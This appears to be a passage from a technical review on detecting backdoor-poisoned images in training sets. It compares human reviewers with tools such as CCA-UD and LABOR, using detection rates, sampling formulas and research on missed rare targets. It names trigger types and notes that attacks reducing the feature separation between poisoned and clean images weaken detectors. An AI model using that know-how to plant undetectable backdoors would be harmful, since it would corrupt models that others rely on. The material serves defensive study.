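Images poisoned by a clean-label attack share most of their features with the rest of their class, so there may be less to distinguish them. They also have no wrong label for a program such as LABOR to find. CCA-UD found more than 95% of the clean-label poisoned images in tests on digits, but the attack succeeded for only three to five of the ten classes, and the result may not hold for attacks that hide the trigger.

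In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha and colleagues used spectral signatures to search for their poisoned images. Although they told the program which class to inspect, it found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes. The poisoned and clean images were too close together in feature space for the poisoned ones to have a strong shared direction. An attacker who reduces the separation between poisoned and clean images can weaken any detector that depends on it, so a clean result from one program does not prove that the data are clean.

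Greyscale conversion can interfere with detection too. If it removes a chroma trigger before training, the network's features will contain little trace of the tampering. A developer checking for tampering should therefore run these programs on a network trained on the original colour images.

### Software and people compared by kind of trigger

No experiment has tested all of these programs and human reviewers on the same poisoned dataset, so the comparison below is approximate. The programs' results come mostly from researchers testing their own methods at fairly high poisoning rates.

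| Kind of trigger | Software | People | Likely advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed visible patch | CCA-UD usually found 98% or more at rates of 5% and above. | They found about nine in ten. | Similar for each image |
| Faint fixed pattern | The variance-based method had an F1 score of 93% at 10% strength on CIFAR-10 with one target class. | They missed many faint patterns. | Software |
| Gentle warp | CCA-UD averaged 99.6% on CIFAR-10 tests that included warping. | They found between 18% and 61%. | Software |
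| Colour filter | CCA-UD, LABOR and the variance-based method have no reported test. | Unprepared viewers found about a third without the original. | Unknown |
| Trigger absent from the training images | Spectral signatures found nothing for most class pairs. | They can see only faint noise. | Neither is reliable |

Software has the clearest advantage over visual inspection when the trigger is a warp or a faint pattern, because the network may have learned to respond to it as strongly as to a conspicuous trigger such as a yellow square.

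People may do better than software when only a handful of images contain an obvious patch. A program that searches for groups of similar images needs enough examples to form one, whereas a reviewer can suspect a single stop sign with a square on it in the "speed limit" folder. The reviewer still has to see that image, which becomes less likely as the dataset grows.

Visual inspection and automated detection are both weak against a small number of correctly labelled images with faint changes, because each image looks ordinary to a viewer and its features are close to those of other images with the same label.

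## Checking a 50,000-image dataset by eye and by software

Detection rates for single images don't show how well a check would work on a whole dataset, where clean images far outnumber poisoned ones. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten equal classes, and an attacker has poisoned 500 of them (1%), all with the same label. No one has published an audit of exactly this kind, so the results are illustrative and based on laboratory rates.

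### One pass by eye

If p is the poisoned share, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In *Hide and Seek*, the students who had seen three clean examples flagged 17.8% of warped images, 99.1% of images with the easiest patch to spot and 12.46% of clean images. The table applies these rates to the 50,000-image dataset and to a second version with 50 poisoned images (0.1%).

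| Trigger | Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | 500 | 89 | 6,168 | 1.4% |
| Easiest patch | 500 | 496 | 6,168 | 7.4% |
| Warp | 50 | 9 | 6,224 | 0.14% |
| Easiest patch | 50 | 50 | 6,224 | 0.8% |

Even when the reviewer catches nearly every patch, about 12 clean images are flagged for each poisoned one. The total number of flags is almost no help in detecting warps, because a clean set would produce about 6,230 flags and the set with 500 warps produces 6,257.

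The false alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. It stayed below 5.5% for ordinary ImageNet photographs. A rate of 5.5% would reduce the false alarms to about 2,700 and raise the share of correct flags for the patch to about 15%.

One pass through 50,000 images takes about 46 hours at the students' median speed of 3.3 seconds per image, not counting a second look at the roughly 6,000 flagged images. A separate greyscale pass would double the time, and no study reports the rates needed to predict what it would add.

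### Checking a sample

A reviewer with less time can check n images chosen at random. Two formulas describe what to expect:

chance that the sample contains a poisoned image = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance that the reviewer flags a poisoned image = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

| | 1% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 300 images contain at least one poisoned image | 95% | 26% |
| Reviewer flags at least one, easiest patch | 95% | 26% |
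| Reviewer flags at least one, warp | 41% | 5% |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance of flagging one, easiest patch | about 300 | about 3,000 |
| Sample needed for a 95% chance of flagging one, warp | about 1,700 | about 16,800 |

A reviewer can flag a poisoned image without discovering the attack, because in a sample of 300 they would also flag about 37 clean images. Three images with the same patch might stand out among those 37, but a single warped image would not.

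### Looking at one class at a time

The formulas assume that the reviewer judges each image separately. A reviewer who views a class as a grid of thumbnails can also notice repetition. In the attacked class, one image in ten is poisoned, so a grid of 100 would show about ten copies of the same patch. The chance of at least two copies is over 99.9%, compared with 26% for 100 images drawn from the whole set. With only 50 poisoned images, the chance for the attacked class falls to 26%.

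A grid should therefore make patches much easier to find than the detection rates for images viewed one at a time suggest, though none of the viewer studies measured this. It probably helps less with warps and faint noise, which are harder to see in small images.

The labels offer another clue, but ordinary labelling mistakes make it less useful. Liu and colleagues cite an average labelling error rate of 3.3% across ten image collections, which would mean about 1,630 ordinary mistakes in this set. Even if all 500 poisoned images had the wrong label, they would make up less than a quarter of the mislabelled images. They would still stand out as a group, because they would all be in the same class.

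### Why people miss rare targets

The students' rates may not hold for someone who has already looked at thousands of clean images. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer face a similar problem, because nearly all the images they read show no cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12% of the cancers.

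The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the share of cancers was not the only difference between it and the clinic. But the missed cancers were not all hard to see, since all six readers in the later session found the same seven of the 15 missed in the clinic.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, viewers became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other items (d′ in signal detection theory) did not reliably change.

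If this shift toward caution reduced the students' false alarm rate from 12.46% to 2% and d′ stayed the same, they would still catch 93% of the patches, and about 32% of their flags would be right. That would make the search for patches more efficient, but they would catch only about 3% of the warps, or 17 of the 500, so the search for warps would be nearly useless.

It isn't clear how strongly the shift would affect a dataset reviewer. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when viewers learned after every answer whether they were right, and a reviewer gets no such feedback. They also describe classification experiments in which people without feedback shifted the other way and counted more doubtful items as targets. Few of the studies they combined had targets in fewer than 1% of trials, and smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. *Visual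 Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because the task was easy, and finding a conspicuous patch may be just as easy.

Inattention may explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds had been on the task. Like dataset reviewers, the participants received no feedback. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses. Shorter sessions might therefore help, although the study did not test them.

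Another option is to plant known examples. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people found more rare targets when the researchers mixed 50 extra trials with known targets into 250 ordinary ones. But the benefit depended on the planted targets closely resembling the real ones, so planting patches would probably not prepare a reviewer for warps. Planted images also let a developer measure the reviewer's own detection rate instead of using a rate measured in students.

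### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only with images that the first one missed, so the benefit depends on whether both make the same mistakes. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested a related question by showing the same people each display twice. If the two miss rates are P₁ and P₂, the share of targets missed both times should be

P₁ × P₂ if the errors are random, or the smaller of P₁ and P₂ if the same targets always cause trouble

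The results for clearly visible letters closely matched the first formula. Faint letters produced more repeated misses. Two people may differ from each other more than one person differs between two viewings, but the pattern suggests that a second reviewer is more likely to catch an overlooked patch than an overlooked warp.

If two reviewers made independent errors and the developer counted every image that either flagged, they would find 162 of the 500 warps instead of 89, but they would also flag about 11,600 clean images. If the reviewers always missed the same images, they would still find only 89 warps.

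Keeping only the images that both reviewers flagged has the opposite effect. For the easiest patch, it would leave 491 poisoned images and about 770 clean ones, so 39% of the remaining images would be poisoned. For warps, only 16 poisoned images would remain. In practice, false alarms would probably not fall this far, because both reviewers are likely to suspect the same odd-looking clean images. According to Becker and colleagues, the evidence on whether paired searchers miss fewer rare targets is inconclusive.

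### The same dataset through software

When 1% of CIFAR-10 images carried a white square, LABOR, the method in which people name groups of images, removed 5,253 images. This test closely matches the illustration. Luo and colleagues don't report how many of the removed images were poisoned, but their tests at other poisoning rates allow a rough estimate. LABOR removed 5,761 images at 3%, 6,538 at 5% and 7,246 at 7%. The 7% test had 3,000 more poisoned images than the 1% test, but LABOR removed only about 2,000 more images.

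Assuming LABOR's detection and false alarm rates were the same in all four tests, fitting a straight line to the counts gives a detection rate of about 77% and a false alarm rate of about 10%. These estimates are rough because the grouping of images can vary between runs.

CCA-UD, the program from Guo and colleagues, does much better in reported tests, with an average detection rate of 99.6% and an average false alarm rate of 0.2% on CIFAR-10. In the illustration, 10% of the attacked class is poisoned, just above the lowest poisoning rate in those tests.

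| Check and trigger | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Flags that are right | Viewing time | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By eye, warp | 89 | 6,168 | 1.4% | 46 hours | None |
| By eye, easiest patch | 496 | 6,168 | 7.4% | 46 hours | None |
| LABOR, white square | about 390 | about 4,860 | about 7% | about 10 minutes | Train two networks |
| CCA-UD, squares and warps | 498 | 99 | 83% | None | Train one network and group its features |

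The viewing time for LABOR assumes that a person looks at fewer than 20 images in each of ten groups, at the students' speed. Luo and colleagues ran their experiments on two consumer graphics cards but don't report running times. Removing the flagged images doesn't repair a network that has already learned the backdoor, so both methods also require retraining.

The rows are not strictly comparable. The human rates are averages over six image collections, while the software rates come only from CIFAR-10. The students saw no labels, whereas LABOR depends on them. CCA-UD had trusted images from every class. Its false alarm rate covers only clean images in the attacked class, but the table applies it to all ten classes. At the 5% rate that CCA-UD had on handwritten digits, it would flag 2,475 clean images, and only 17% of its flags would be right.

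Neither program has a published result for the version with 50 poisoned images. At its estimated rates, LABOR would flag nearly 4,900 images, about 39 of them poisoned. The 50 images are 1% of a class, well below any rate at which CCA-UD has been tested, so even a rough figure for it would be a guess.

### Letting software choose what people look at

Software can also reduce the number of images a person has to inspect. When Turner and colleagues ranked images by how badly their labels fitted, the top 300 included about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones. A reviewer could look through those 300 in 17 minutes and, at the students' average rate of 89% for patches, would flag about 18 poisoned images and 35 clean ones. A program could then search the rest of the dataset for the mark the 18 share.

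How much a person's judgement adds depends on the trigger. It changes the odds that an image is poisoned as follows:

odds after a flag = odds before × d ÷ f

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

The table uses the students' detection rates and the 12.46% false alarm rate. A multiplier close to 1 means the person's opinion adds almost no information.

| Trigger | Detection rate | A flag multiplies the odds by | A pass multiplies the odds by |
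|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest patch | 99.1% | 8.0 | 0.01 |
| Patches on average | 89.0% | 7.1 | 0.13 |
| Noise from backdoor attacks | 70–80% | 5.6–6.4 | 0.23–0.34 |
| Colour filter | 33–39% | 2.6–3.1 | 0.70–0.77 |
| Warp | 17.8% | 1.4 | 0.94 |

Human confirmation is informative for patches and most backdoor noise. For a colour filter, a reviewer's flag is modest evidence of tampering, but a pass is only weak evidence that the image is clean. For a warp, neither result changes the odds of tampering much.

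A developer who gives the reviewer the final decision could end up returning poisoned images that the software caught to the training set. A person could check all 597 images flagged by CCA-UD in about 33 minutes. If the trigger were the easiest patch, they would leave 494 poisoned images flagged and clear all but about 12 of the 99 clean ones. If it were a warp, they would leave only 89 poisoned images flagged and return 409 to the training set. In both cases, more than 12 clean images could stay flagged, because images that look unusual to a program may also look unusual to a person.

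When the trigger is a warp, a wrong label is a better clue than how the image looks. If the labels are correct, testing the network, as CCA-UD does, is more informative than a reviewer's opinion.
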